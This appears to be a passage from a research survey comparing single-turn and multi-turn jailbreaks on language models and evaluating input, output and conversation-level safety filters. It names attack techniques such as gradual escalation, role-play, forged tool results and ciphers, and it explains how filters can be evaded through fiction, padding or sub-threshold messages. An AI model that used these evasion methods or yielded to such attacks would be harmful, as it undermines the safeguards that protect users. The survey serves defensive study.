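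Here $S(k)$ is the success rate after $k$ attempts, $A$ is the ceiling it approaches, and $B$ and $c$ set where the curve starts and how fast it rises. Independent attempts are the special case in which $A = B = 1$ and $c = -\ln(1-p)$. A ceiling below 1 would mean that some goals can't be achieved however many attempts the attacker makes.

An input filter would have a better chance of catching repeated single-turn attacks than a multi-turn attack, even if both succeeded equally often, because each repeated attempt contains the whole attack in one message.

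### Tests on the same goals

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by trying each of 100 harmful goals in three ways. The direct attack was a plain request. The persistent attacker repeated that request up to ten times, rewording it after each refusal. The escalating attacker began with safe, related topics and moved gradually towards the request, also within ten turns. The same judge assessed all three.

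| | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeated request | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repetition added only two to six points. If the tries had been independent, ten tries at 5% each would have succeeded at least once against Llama-3.3-70B about 40% of the time, but the observed rate was 9%. Escalation added another 35 to 59 points on top of repetition. For these models, more turns alone were clearly not enough, and how the attacker used them mattered a great deal.

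This is strong evidence that escalation works better than repeating a plain request. The resampling argument concerns crafted single-turn attacks, so this result doesn't refute it. Ten different jailbreak prompts in ten fresh chats might have done much better than ten rewordings of a plain request. The persistent attacker also left every refusal in the conversation, and a model that has already refused may be more likely to refuse again.

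A second experiment tested whether the order of the turns matters. Before each of 50 forbidden requests, the researchers asked supporting questions that rose from mild to severe, stayed mild, or were mixed at random. With Llama-3, the rising order succeeded for 41 requests, against 23 and 24 for the other two arrangements. With each of the other six models, at least one of those arrangements tied with the rising order or came within four requests of it. The survey presents the results as evidence that deliberately organising the questions helps across all seven models, but only Llama-3 shows a clear advantage for the rising order over both alternatives.

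*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same goals, allowing one attempt per goal in each format. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. A separate attack program wrote the single-turn prompts, so part of the gap could come from that program writing weaker attacks.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) used the same attacks in both formats and found a much smaller difference, with average success rates of 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for multi-turn versions. Two of the models showed opposite patterns. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single prompt, and in 33.3% of cases only the single prompt worked. The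 models are old, but the method is useful. Testing only single prompts would have missed many of the failures in Claude 3 Opus, and testing only conversations would have missed some in both models.

### A replay of payment attacks

The most recent evidence against a general multi-turn effect comes from a narrow setting. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attacks that people wrote during a public competition with a $6,500 prize pool. Competitors tried to make an AI agent in a simulated bank send money to a recipient that its policy did not allow. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

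The multi-turn replay sent all of an attacker's messages in order, while the single-turn replay sent only the last one. An attack succeeded if a forbidden payment went through. A program could check this from the transaction records, so disagreement between judges could not affect the result. The table covers the three competition levels whose policies allowed some recipients and forbade others. It shows forbidden payments out of all evaluations, with no extra check on the agent's payments.

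| Attack family | Single-turn replay | Multi-turn replay |
|---|---|---|
| JSON injection (text that imitates structured data) | 1 / 2,184 | 112 / 2,183 |
| Claim of authority | 5 / 18,885 | 13 / 17,666 |
| Direct request for a transfer | 1 / 13,188 | 3 / 12,730 |
| Prompt injection | 1 / 1,358 | 1 / 1,341 |
| Self-granted capability | 2 / 210 | 1 / 204 |
| Four other families combined (emotional manipulation, other social engineering, privilege escalation, reconnaissance) | 0 / 3,499 | 0 / 3,394 |

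The columns total 10 forbidden payments in the single-turn replay and 130 in the multi-turn replay. JSON injection accounts for 111 of the 120 extra payments. Without that family, the totals are 9 and 18, and those payments are too few and too closely related to support a general conclusion. One competitor's session produced 67 of the 140 payments in the table.

Nearly all the JSON injection successes used a forged result from the bank's tool for verifying recipients, as if the check had already approved the payment. Attackers included this forgery in 103 attempts from eight sessions. It worked on seven of the 14 models and produced 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 multi-turn evaluations, compared with one payment in 532 single-turn evaluations.

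Given the difference in evaluations, and since 532 is 38 attacks times 14 models, the forged result was probably missing from the last message in most of the 103 attempts. For those attempts, the single-turn replay removed the key part of the attack along with the earlier turns. The replay therefore shows that the earlier text mattered, but not whether the attack needed several turns. Putting all the text into one message would test that.

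Both replays also used fixed messages, so they miss any benefit a real attacker would get from reading each model's replies and adapting. The attack families tested do not include role-play, and a payment agent with a list of approved recipients is very different from a chatbot that someone is trying to coax into giving dangerous advice. Uchibeke likewise treats the result as a caution about average multi-turn effects, not a contradiction of earlier studies.

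Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops a payment check that the same benchmark tests. That interest matters most for the comparison between agents with and without the check, and less for the table above, which compares two kinds of replay without the check. The evaluations are public, so other researchers can recount them.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks multi-turn attacks into components, gives three possible reasons why one method beats another: better prompts, a better policy for deciding what to do next, or a larger search budget. Comparisons of multi-turn with single-turn attacks also mix several causes, so researchers need to hold five things equal to measure the effect of the conversation itself.

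A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks uses the same goals for both, because mild requests will succeed more often than dangerous ones in either format. Both formats should also get the same number of tries, with each reply from the target model counted as one try. Otherwise a ten-turn conversation gets ten chances but counts as one try. The same person or program should carry out both kinds of attack, with the same instructions. Feedback should match too, so a single-turn attacker should be able to read a refusal and write a better prompt in a new chat. The same judge should score every reply against the original goal, without knowing which format produced it.

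A suitable experiment would give one attacker the same goals and nine replies per goal under three conditions:

1. Nine separate chats of one message each, with no access to earlier replies.
2. Nine separate chats of one message each, with access to earlier replies.
3. One conversation of nine turns.

Suppose one try succeeds for 3% of goals, extra tries raise that to 24%, adding feedback raises it to 36%, and continuing the same conversation raises it to 40%. In this invented example, 21 of the 37 added points come from extra tries, 12 from feedback and four from continuing the conversation. Comparing only 3% with 40% would therefore overstate the multi-turn effect. A study with only 100 goals could not reliably distinguish four points from chance.

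Researchers could add a fourth condition that puts the attacker's messages from a successful conversation into a single prompt. If the prompt worked as well as the conversation, the model would have been responding to the content and not to its gradual delivery. An input filter would also receive the whole attack at once, so the same test could show how much harder the attack is to detect when its text is spread over several turns.

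## Screening a single message

An input filter is most likely to catch an attack that fits in one message, because it receives all the evidence at once and may recognise a template that attackers have used before. Blocking the message also stops the model from generating anything. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Meta's filter model Llama Guard stopped at least 95% of the otherwise successful attacks made by varying known templates, but at most a quarter of those from PAIR, a program that uses a language model to write and revise each attack.

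### What the filter reads

The simplest input filter receives only the newest message. Qwen3Guard, a family of open filter models described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also receives the earlier dialogue but labels the latest message. The operator's system prompt is useful too, especially for role-play. For example, a companion app's system prompt may assign the model a character. Without that prompt, a filter can't distinguish a user who says "stay in character" as the app intends from one who says it to override the app's design.

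Text from third parties needs a separate check, because an instruction is normal in a user's message but suspicious inside an email. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a filter service for models on its cloud platform, therefore has one shield for user prompts and another for documents.

Many systems normalise text before classifying it. They replace look-alike characters with standard ones, remove invisible characters and decode common encodings, so that disguised words return to their ordinary spelling. Normalising can damage innocent text, such as a programmer's question about an encoding, so it is safer to give the filter both the original and the normalised text.

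Another option is to train the filter on disguised text. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic translated and paraphrased their training examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, alone and in combination. Their output filter checked the reply without the question, so they also trained the input filter to block requests for coded replies that make sense only alongside the question.

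### Predicting the topic or the technique

Qwen3Guard mainly predicts which of eight harmful topics a text contains, including violence, self-harm and personal information. It also has a "jailbreak" label for explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training. The filter applies this label only to inputs, and labels replies by whatever harm they contain.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields predicts which technique an attack uses. Microsoft lists four classes for user prompts: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations, role-play and encoding. The role-play class includes asking the system to act as a persona that lacks its limits, and giving it human qualities such as emotions or opinions.

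A topic filter can catch a harmful request inside an unfamiliar role-play if the topic is still visible. But it isn't designed to flag a request for the secret word in the earlier game, because word games are not on any list of harms. A technique filter might catch that attack if the player used a known kind of role-play, but it may also flag players who only want to talk to a pirate character.

Either kind of filter can learn misleading patterns from its training data. If most examples that begin "how to make" concern weapons, the filter may learn to flag the phrase itself. Qwen Team therefore paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, such as a question about baking a cake.

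Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic labelled examples by topic and used jailbreak techniques only to disguise them. They began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests and replies of both kinds. The researchers found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

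### From a score to a response

The filter flags a message when its score crosses a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output filters and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying under fixed limits on false alarms.

Qwen Team added a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe" for cases where reasonable policies differ. They trained a stricter and a looser model on one half of their data and used them to label the other half, then swapped the halves. They labeled an example controversial when the two models disagreed. The operator can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

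A system can flag a message without blocking it. Prompt Shields reports separately whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the message, so an operator can log attacks without interrupting users. Other systems add a safety instruction for the model or send the message to a slower filter. If the system blocks the message, the user usually sees a refusal or an error. A specific explanation helps both honest users and attackers reword the request.

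### Cost, delay and coverage

| Type of filter | Cost and delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Almost none | Wording that someone has already listed |
| Small trained classifier | Low | Harms and techniques like those in its training data |
| Guard model that reads a written policy | High, because it reasons before answering | Any rule that the operator can describe |
| Probe on internal activations | Low if the guarded model has already computed them | Attacks that leave a recognisable trace in those activations |

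Pattern matching works well against exact copies of a famous prompt but poorly against edited ones. Tests by Shen and colleagues showed that edited prompts can be just as effective as the original.

A trained classifier can tolerate more variation and still be small. Qwen3Guard's smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters, and its average score on English prompts was within two points of the 8-billion-parameter version's. But adding a rule usually requires new labelled examples and more training.

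Guard models that read a written policy avoid this retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as part of its input, so an operator can change a rule by editing a document. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than this more flexible approach. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three versions of a filter made only by prompting a general-purpose model. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

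To save time and computing power, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model will examine. If a small classifier uses one unit of compute per message, the larger model uses 50, and the classifier passes on 4% of messages, the average is $1 + 0.04 \times 50 = 3$ units per message instead of 50. But the small classifier also limits recall. If it passes on 90% of attacks and the larger model flags 95% of those, the pair catches only $0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$ of attacks.

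A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal states described earlier, instead of the words. Xu and colleagues tested a probe, Hidden State Guard, that runs a separate model to produce the activations. It used 5.9 GB of extra memory and added 3.23 seconds of delay, while Llama Guard used 15.3 GB and added 0.82 seconds. A probe on the guarded model itself needs no second language model. Cunningham and colleagues included probes in Constitutional Classifiers++, the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system.

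### Scores for current guard models

Developers usually report an F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the fraction of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect filter scores 1, or 100 on the scale used here. Two filters can both score 80 while making very different errors. One might miss a third of the harmful messages and raise no false alarms, while the other catches every harmful message, but a third of the messages it flags are harmless.

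The table gives F1 scores for user prompts. The first two columns show scores on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, a set of queries to an open chatbot. The last column shows the average score across the seven English sets that Qwen Team used.

| Filter | OpenAI 2022 | ToxicChat | Seven-set average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.8 | 68.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 81.3 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
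| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 73.5 | 51.3 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9 | 79.3 | Not reported |

Qwen Team report an average score of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B, using whichever of its two modes scored better on each test set. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing which will score better. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, another filter in the comparison.

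The best mode varies because the test sets define harmful content differently. On Aegis, which applies a stricter policy, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0, whereas loose mode scored higher on ToxicChat. Some of the difference between filters' scores therefore comes from how closely each filter's policy matches the test's.

Llama Guard 4, the newest Llama Guard in the comparison, scored lower than Llama Guard 3, which averaged 79.4. Both results come from a competitor's tests. OpenAI produced the gpt-oss-safeguard scores using policies based on its own rules, so small gaps between that row and the others mean little.

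OpenAI also ran a harder test in which a model had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. The 120b version did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. For example, a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies will get all five right only about 47% of the time.

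None of these scores separates role-play from other techniques. OpenAI's jailbreak results for gpt-oss-safeguard measure whether the model produces unsafe text as a chatbot, not whether it detects attacks as a filter. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields lists role-play as a class of attack but gives no detection rates. *Azure Prompt Shields*, a developer page from Mozilla.ai, cites an independent 2025 evaluation that found large gaps in hosted detectors, including Prompt Shields, when attackers adapted to them.

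### Results by technique

Xu and colleagues provide the best breakdown. They ran 13 automated attacks against two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with and without each defence. If an attack's success rate is $\alpha$ without the defence and $\alpha_d$ with it, the defence success rate is

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

This is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the defence removes. The table shows it for seven of the attacks, with the Mistral result first and the Llama result second.

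| Technique (attack) | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Varying known templates (GPTFuzzer) | 98% / 96% | 99% / 100% |
| Reordering the text (Flip) | 96% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| Ciphers (CipherChat) | 90% / 22% | 100% / 100% |
| Other languages (Multijail) | 87% / 72% | 20% / 49% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 33% / 36% | 100% / 100% |
| Revision by a language model (PAIR) | 25% / 0% | 96% / 97% |
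| Several turns (ActorBreaker) | 21% / 52% | 32% / 46% |

Llama Guard did well against recognisable templates and poorly against fluent, varied prompts. Some percentages are based on few cases. The 22% for ciphers, for example, is about 9 of 41 successful attacks. The researchers cite the original 2023 version of Llama Guard but don't say which version they ran, so current versions may perform differently.

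Hidden State Guard stopped at least 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded for 11 of the 13 attacks, all except the multi-turn attack and the one that used other languages. Its results would be more convincing with a test on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The researchers checked that it only slightly reduced performance on mathematics, logic and question answering, but a filter that flagged every unusual prompt could also pass that check. They also say that defences of this kind still need testing against attackers who know about them.

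Role-play has no row because the researchers did not score it separately. A role-play prompt copied from a forum is probably closest to the template row, while a newly written story may be closer to the persuasion or revision rows.

### What still gets past an input filter

Fiction can hide an attack's topic. In the secret-word game, a player might ask for a scene in which a lighthouse keeper signals "what the keeper must never tell" to a passing ship. The message doesn't mention a secret word or the game's rules. A filter could recognise the attack only if it had access to what the model had to hide and could predict what the keeper would signal.

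A filter can also miss a message whose topic is visible if the wording is unlike anything in its training data. More training data and larger filters help. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust overall and that larger input filters lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, but they don't claim that any size eliminates this loss.

In other cases, the harm is visible only in the answer. A request for "a farewell speech by the wizard" is harmless if the wizard says goodbye and a violation if he says the secret word. Because the same message can produce either reply, an input filter will sometimes be wrong whether it blocks the message or lets it through.

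### What an output filter adds

An output filter checks what the model writes, so it doesn't need to detect the role-play if the harmful content is plain in the reply.

Anthropic's 2025 output filter reads the reply as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Let $t_{1:k}$ be the first $k$ of the reply's $T$ tokens, and let $y$ be 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

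$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, continues to train the filter on ordinary text prediction. The second term penalises a wrong estimate at every position, so the filter learns to recognise a harmful reply from its beginning. In use, the system stops the reply as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold.

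A stopped reply can't resume, so one high estimate ends it. A long harmless story therefore gives the filter more chances to stop it by mistake than a short answer. Sharma and colleagues partly account for this by gradually changing the training to use the highest estimate so far.

They also measured what each filter contributed, using a random 10% of the prompts from their human attack test. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input filter, and 0.5% with both input and output filters. The output filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded with only the input filter. The 14% baseline is low, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters.

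Xu and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion, that filtering inputs works best and that fixing replies afterwards is inefficient. However, they tested only one output defence, Aligner, which rewrites replies instead of classifying them. It added almost 30 seconds of delay and sometimes spoiled correct answers. Those results are a good argument against rewriting every reply, but they provide little evidence about a classifier that only decides whether to stop one.

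The choice of policy also affects output filters less. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper on token-by-token filtering, lists average scores for Qwen3Guard-8B on six sets of replies of 83.6 in strict mode and 82.3 in loose mode. The Qwen Team suggests that test sets differ more on prompts because some allow a borderline question in the expectation of a safe answer, while others block the question itself.

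A filter that checks replies can still misclassify harmful content when it appears in a fictional setting, such as a film. Xu and colleagues found that language models used as judges sometimes made this error.

### Anthropic's 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems whose results are easy to confuse. Human testers attacked a strict prototype that refused far too many requests. A later version refused many fewer, but it was tested only against automated attacks.

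For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and none answered more than five with similar detail to that model. Participants tried many methods, including role-play and "Do Anything Now" templates. The most successful reports mainly used innocent-sounding paraphrases, or very long replies that earned points from the automatic grader. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks that left the harmful intent explicit. This fits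 the idea that filters are good at catching recognisable templates, though the researchers give no success rate for role-play alone.

One report did seem to succeed completely, but the cause was a software error. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged the reply, which shows that a product can be unsafe even when its classifier is right.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a real product. The later system, which covered only chemical weapons, produced the fall in jailbreak success to 4.4% mentioned earlier. Anthropic measured that fall on 5,681 automated attacks that used techniques left out of the system's training. The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The system also made the model 23.7%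 more expensive to run.

### False alarms on harmless role-play

The Claude.ai figures cover all kinds of conversation, and the researchers give no separate rate for fiction, games or companion characters. The overall false-positive rate could be low even if the filter often wrongly blocks these conversations. If 2% of conversations are character games, and a filter wrongly blocks 15% of them and nothing else, the overall rate is 0.3%.

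The 0.38-point increase also applies only to a chemical-weapons filter, which is unlikely to block a romance or a game about wizards. A third Anthropic system, which used the later training method but covered the prototype's wider range of weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Filters that detect role-play or a broad range of harms could have much higher rates among people who write fiction. For instance, Qwen Team's violence category includes depictions of violence, so a battle scene in a novel may count as unsafe. Whether that is a false positive depends on the operator's rules.

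Microsoft's role-play class is especially ill-suited to companion apps. Its description includes treating the system as if it had emotions, as a user does when asking a companion character whether it felt lonely. Microsoft's documentation doesn't show how often such messages set off the filter. Microsoft advises operators with too many false positives to switch from blocking to logging and review which kinds of attack cause them. But the documentation's example result has a single "jailbreak" entry that doesn't name the class, so operators may have to classify the flagged messages themselves.

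Developers can avoid some of these errors by blocking harmful content instead of the role. The table compares the two policies in the secret-word game, assuming each filter works as intended.

| Player's message | Block the role | Block the content |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a story about a wizard with an invented word | May block | Allows |
| Asks the model to be an AI without rules and discuss the weather | Blocks | Allows |
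| Asks the model to be an AI without rules and reveal the word | Blocks | Blocks |
| Asks for the word in a simple code | Allows | Blocks, if the filter can read the code |

Blocking the content gives the better result in the first and last rows. In the second row, the better choice depends on the product. A bank loses little if its customer-service assistant refuses to play another AI, but a storytelling app that refused such roles would lose much of its purpose.

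For general chatbots, it makes more sense to block messages based on their content and record the role without acting on it. The record is useful if the harmful request comes several turns later.

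## Scoring a whole conversation

If a filter judges messages one at a time, an attacker can get past it by keeping each message slightly below the threshold. A conversation-level detector may still flag the conversation, because several weak signs can add up to strong evidence.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a certain kind of turn is four times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation. It might be a question that moves a little closer to a forbidden subject. By Bayes' rule, each such turn multiplies the odds of an attack by four, provided the turns are independent. After $k$ of them, the odds are

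$$\frac{1}{999} \times 4^k$$

One such turn raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.4%, which wouldn't justify blocking anyone. Three such turns raise it to 6%, and six raise it to 80%, because $4^6 = 4096$ and $4096/(4096+999) \approx 0.80$.

Independence here means that one suspicious turn makes another no more likely, both among attacks and among harmless conversations. Real turns are not independent. A chemistry student who asks one question about a reactive substance will probably ask several. Suppose the first such question is four times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation, but each later one is only 1.5 times as likely, because harmless conversations that contain one usually contain more. Six questions then give odds of $4 \times 1.5^5 / 999$, or about a 3% probability of an attack. An operator who assumed independence would calculate 80% and block mostly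 harmless conversations.

Dependence between messages can also make the evidence stronger. In the secret-word game, a single yes-or-no question is unremarkable, but a player is unlikely to halve the remaining candidates with every question unless they are searching systematically.

Harmless turns lower the estimated probability of an attack. If small talk is half as likely in an attack as in an ordinary conversation, three turns of it divide the odds of an attack by eight, which lowers the probability from 80% to about 33%. An attacker can add small talk with little effort, so a detector that gives full weight to harmless turns is easy to fool.

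### Rereading the full transcript

The most direct design is to give a language model the whole conversation after each turn and have it classify the conversation as an attack or not. The model has all the text and can take account of how the turns relate, but this takes a lot of computation. Most language models compare every token with every other token, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Joined together, they require about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the model. Reading them separately would require about 1.6 million.

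A model that receives the whole conversation can still miss the attack. Hu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to check full conversations for the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak tactics. Even when one positive check was enough to flag a conversation, recall was only 47.1%, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, also divide the question into parts, which they call gates. A separate 8-billion-parameter model answers each one:

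- Intent: what would a full answer let someone do in the real world? A fictional setting doesn't change the verdict if the answer would still provide a dangerous capability.
- Context: does the user claim a role, a permission or an override to unlock an answer? The gate treats such claims as unverified.
- Consistency: does the conversation escalate towards a harmful goal, or split one into pieces?
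- Output: does the proposed reply contain something harmful?

The first three gates run before the protected model answers, and any gate can block the turn. Guida and colleagues chose this rule over averaging so that three low-risk verdicts could not outweigh one high-risk verdict. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a small Mistral model on four attack sets, and the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that each defence refused. The human-written attacks come from the Scale AI collection described earlier. Guida and colleagues tested their own versions of THRD and TCA, two earlier designs that reduce the conversation to one risk score.

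| Defence | Single prompts | Crescendo (gradual escalation) | SafeMTData (multi-turn) | Human-written, multi-turn | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 10 | 30 | 74 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 38 | 3 |
| THRD-style | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| TCA-style | 0 | 6 | 24 | 50 | 14 |
| Cognitive Firewall | 1 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

The improvement on the human-written attacks is large, but each multi-turn set has only 50 attacks. The 14% success rate is seven attacks out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 26%. In the SafeMTData column, more attacks succeeded with Llama Guard than with no defence, which suggests that differences of a few attacks are noise. The model that judged success and the model that runs the gates are also both from the Qwen family, so they could make the same mistakes.

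The 8% refusal rate doesn't cover the consistency gate, because the harmless test prompts are single messages and that gate never acts on a first message. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the gate would interrupt a student whose questions become steadily more specific. The system also needs three or four model calls for each turn, unless an early gate blocks the message.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ reduces the computation needed to check answers in context. Cunningham and colleagues use a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive one. They combine it with probes on the guarded model's activations. They report that the complete system needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of their exchange classifier alone, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

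### Combining scores from separate turns

Checking every message with a language model is too slow for some operators. For example, a company may run a proxy, a program that passes messages between an application and a model, and want it to decide almost instantly. Corll estimates that a language-model classifier adds 100 to 500 milliseconds per request. His alternative searches each message for listed phrases, gives the message a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and combines the scores.

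Averaging the message scores fails because more messages with the same score don't raise the average. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there are two messages or two hundred, even if later messages are weighted more heavily. An average can never exceed the highest single score, so if no message reaches the threshold, the conversation can't either. Corll tried a weighted average on nine hand-written attacks with a threshold of 0.7, and five scored only 0.3 to 0.5 even though every user message matched a listed pattern.

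His formula, published in March 2026, starts from the highest score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \max_i s_i + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(c-1) + b$$

Here $m$ is the fraction of messages with a match and $c$ is the number of different pattern categories that appear. The bonus $b$ includes 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three consecutive turns and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The total can't exceed 1, and the proxy blocks at 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category now give $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$. If only one of the four matches, the total is about 0.61 and the proxy lets the conversation continue.

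Corll tested this on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It detected 90.8% of the attacks (its recall) and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.859.

These results probably overstate how well the formula would do against real attackers. Corll built 579 of the attacks from sentences that fit four of the detector's own pattern categories. He states that he tuned the formula on one data set and tested it on another, but the tuning chart and the final results cover the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations and show the same rates. The detector caught none of the attacks in two other sets, which included gradual escalation in innocent language. Corll excluded both sets as outside the scope of phrase matching, but a conversation-level detector is most needed for attacks like these.

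The formula also doesn't fully measure persistence, because $m$ is a fraction, not a count. As published, it gives the same score of 0.95 to one suspicious message out of one as to forty out of forty. An attacker can lower the score by padding the conversation with harmless messages. For example, four suspicious messages out of ten give $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.68$, just under the threshold.

The bonus for repetition could flag innocent users. Someone who pastes in a long paragraph four times with small edits, asking for a proofread each time, would reach a score of 0.7 without using any suspicious phrases. In Corll's tests, the false alarms came from real conversations whose wording matched the patterns, including requests for the model to stay in character. Better patterns might help, but role-play attacks and ordinary role-play share much of their vocabulary.

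### Shorter versions of the conversation

Another way to save money is to shorten the conversation so that a single-message guard model can read it. Corll describes one such method, Defensive M2S, which turns the conversation into a single list with hyphens and passes it to Qwen3Guard. The method had 93.8% recall and reduced the tokens the guard model processed by 94.6%.

Such a large reduction must remove most of the text. In the secret-word game, a list of the player's twelve questions would preserve the pattern of the search, but if it left out the model's yes-or-no answers, the guard could not tell how much the player had learned. The 93.8% also means little without a false-positive rate.

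*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents G-Guard, a detector that instead converts the conversation into a graph. G-Guard extracts the people, things and ideas in each user message and connects those that are related. It adds a node for the message itself and joins the new graph to the one from earlier turns. A harmful idea from the second message can therefore remain connected to the sixth, even if the sixth doesn't mention it. A graph neural network, which passes information along the connections, then classifies the newest message.

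G-Guard also searches a store of short questions that people or programs have labelled harmful or harmless, and adds the most similar question and its label to the graph. To limit computation in long conversations, it keeps only the parts of the graph connected to the messages that seem most relevant. This kept its speed stable beyond 500 messages, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may discard evidence when an attacker spreads the purpose over many turns.

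G-Guard's recall was 100% on conversations derived from HarmBench, 96% on a set generated with ChatGPT and 79% on conversations derived from JailbreakBench. The 100% means little because the HarmBench set seems to contain only attacks. Precision on JailbreakBench was 75%. If about half of those conversations were attacks, as seems likely from the other figures, G-Guard flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones, which is far too many for a public chatbot.

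Test questions may also have leaked into the store. Huang and colleagues filled the store with questions from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, and built the test conversations from the same kinds of sources. If a conversation's original question was in the store, G-Guard could look up its label instead of recognising the attack. Without the store, accuracy on JailbreakBench fell from 76% to 53%, close to chance.

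### A detector trained on whole conversations

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler use a two-level detector that keeps more of the text but takes less computation than rereading it all. The first level is a language model that reads up to 256 tokens of each message separately and produces a 768-number summary of the message and a representation of each token. The second level compares the summaries to determine how the messages relate, and can also use individual tokens from any message. The first-level model has 278 million parameters, far fewer than most guard models.

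The detector was trained on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks, and tested on another 14,038, including 5,856 attacks. Some of the harmless conversations were structured like attacks, such as long discussions that gradually became more complex. The table compares detectors on the test set.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% |
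| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The two-level detector's F1 score was 0.94. The third row is the most informative comparison because that version processes the messages with the same kind of small model and differs only in how it combines them. Replacing the second level with an average lowers recall by 16.5 points, so Corll's objection to averages also applies to learned representations.

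In a version whose second level could compare summaries but not look back at tokens, recall stayed at 90.8% but the false-positive rate rose to 5.1%. The relations between messages were enough to find most attacks, and the exact words helped avoid flagging harmless conversations with a similar structure.

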